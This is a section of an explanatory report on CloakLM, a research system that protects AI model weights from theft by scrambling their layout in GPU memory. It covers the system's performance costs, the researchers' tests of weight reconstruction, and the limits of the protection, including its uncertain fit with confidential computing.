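### Scrambling the layout of GPU memory

CloakLM, the software by Jain and colleagues introduced earlier, scrambles the plaintext weights in GPU memory in three steps:

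1. It fills spare capacity on the PCIe connection with harmless traffic, which slows down an attacker who is copying memory over the same connection.
2. It loads the layers in random order, so that their addresses no longer show their sequence.
3. It scatters each layer across physical memory in 2-megabyte pages, and can move the pages again while the model is running.

The inference software still works with an orderly layout, because the GPU translates its addresses into the scattered physical ones. In tests on NVIDIA L40S GPUs, the share of address ranges stored in continuous physical memory fell from 91 to 2.4 percent for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and from 96 to 1.6 percent for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model.

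Jain and colleagues measured no slowdown in generating answers when they reshuffled the pages only once every 1,000 or more steps, but more frequent reshuffling reduced performance. Shuffling the pages took 1.6 to 3 seconds, depending on the model and the number of GPUs. The extra PCIe traffic had a larger effect on loading, adding 9.1 seconds for the 8-billion-parameter model and 35.5 seconds for one with 30 billion. If this pattern of a little over a second per billion parameters continued, the trillion-parameter example would take about 20 minutes longer to load.

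To test the protection, the researchers copied GPU memory and tried to rebuild the model by rearranging the continuous segments until the model gave a known correct answer. In about eight hours, they could reconstruct up to 11 gigabytes without CloakLM, but not even 64 megabytes with it. A 64-megabyte model fills 32 pages, which can be arranged in about 2.6 × 10^35 orders.

This number overstates the protection if an attacker can test pages separately. Someone who could tell whether one page follows another would need at most a few hundred comparisons to put 32 pages in order. Neighbouring pages from the same layer may have similar statistical patterns, and a thief with an earlier version of the model could use it as a guide. The experiment didn't include such methods.

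The evidence on PCIe recording is thinner. Jain and colleagues had no recording hardware, so they simulated the traffic, and they used a small image classifier that chooses between two answers. Loading its layers in random order reduced the stolen copy's accuracy from about 90 to 50 percent, which is no better than guessing. It is unclear how well this carries over to a large language model. The extra traffic increased the time to copy 48 gigabytes from 45 seconds to just over eight minutes, a minor delay for an attacker who can stay connected for a day.

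CloakLM also relies on the host's operating system and hypervisor to protect the map that undoes the scrambling, although a TEE is meant to keep secrets from this software. Jain and colleagues present CloakLM as an addition to confidential computing but didn't test the two together. In confidential mode, PCIe transfers are already encrypted and much slower, so the extra traffic would help less and could delay loading further. Scattering the pages is more promising in this mode, because it would add work for an attacker who gets past the GPU's access controls and finds the weights unencrypted.
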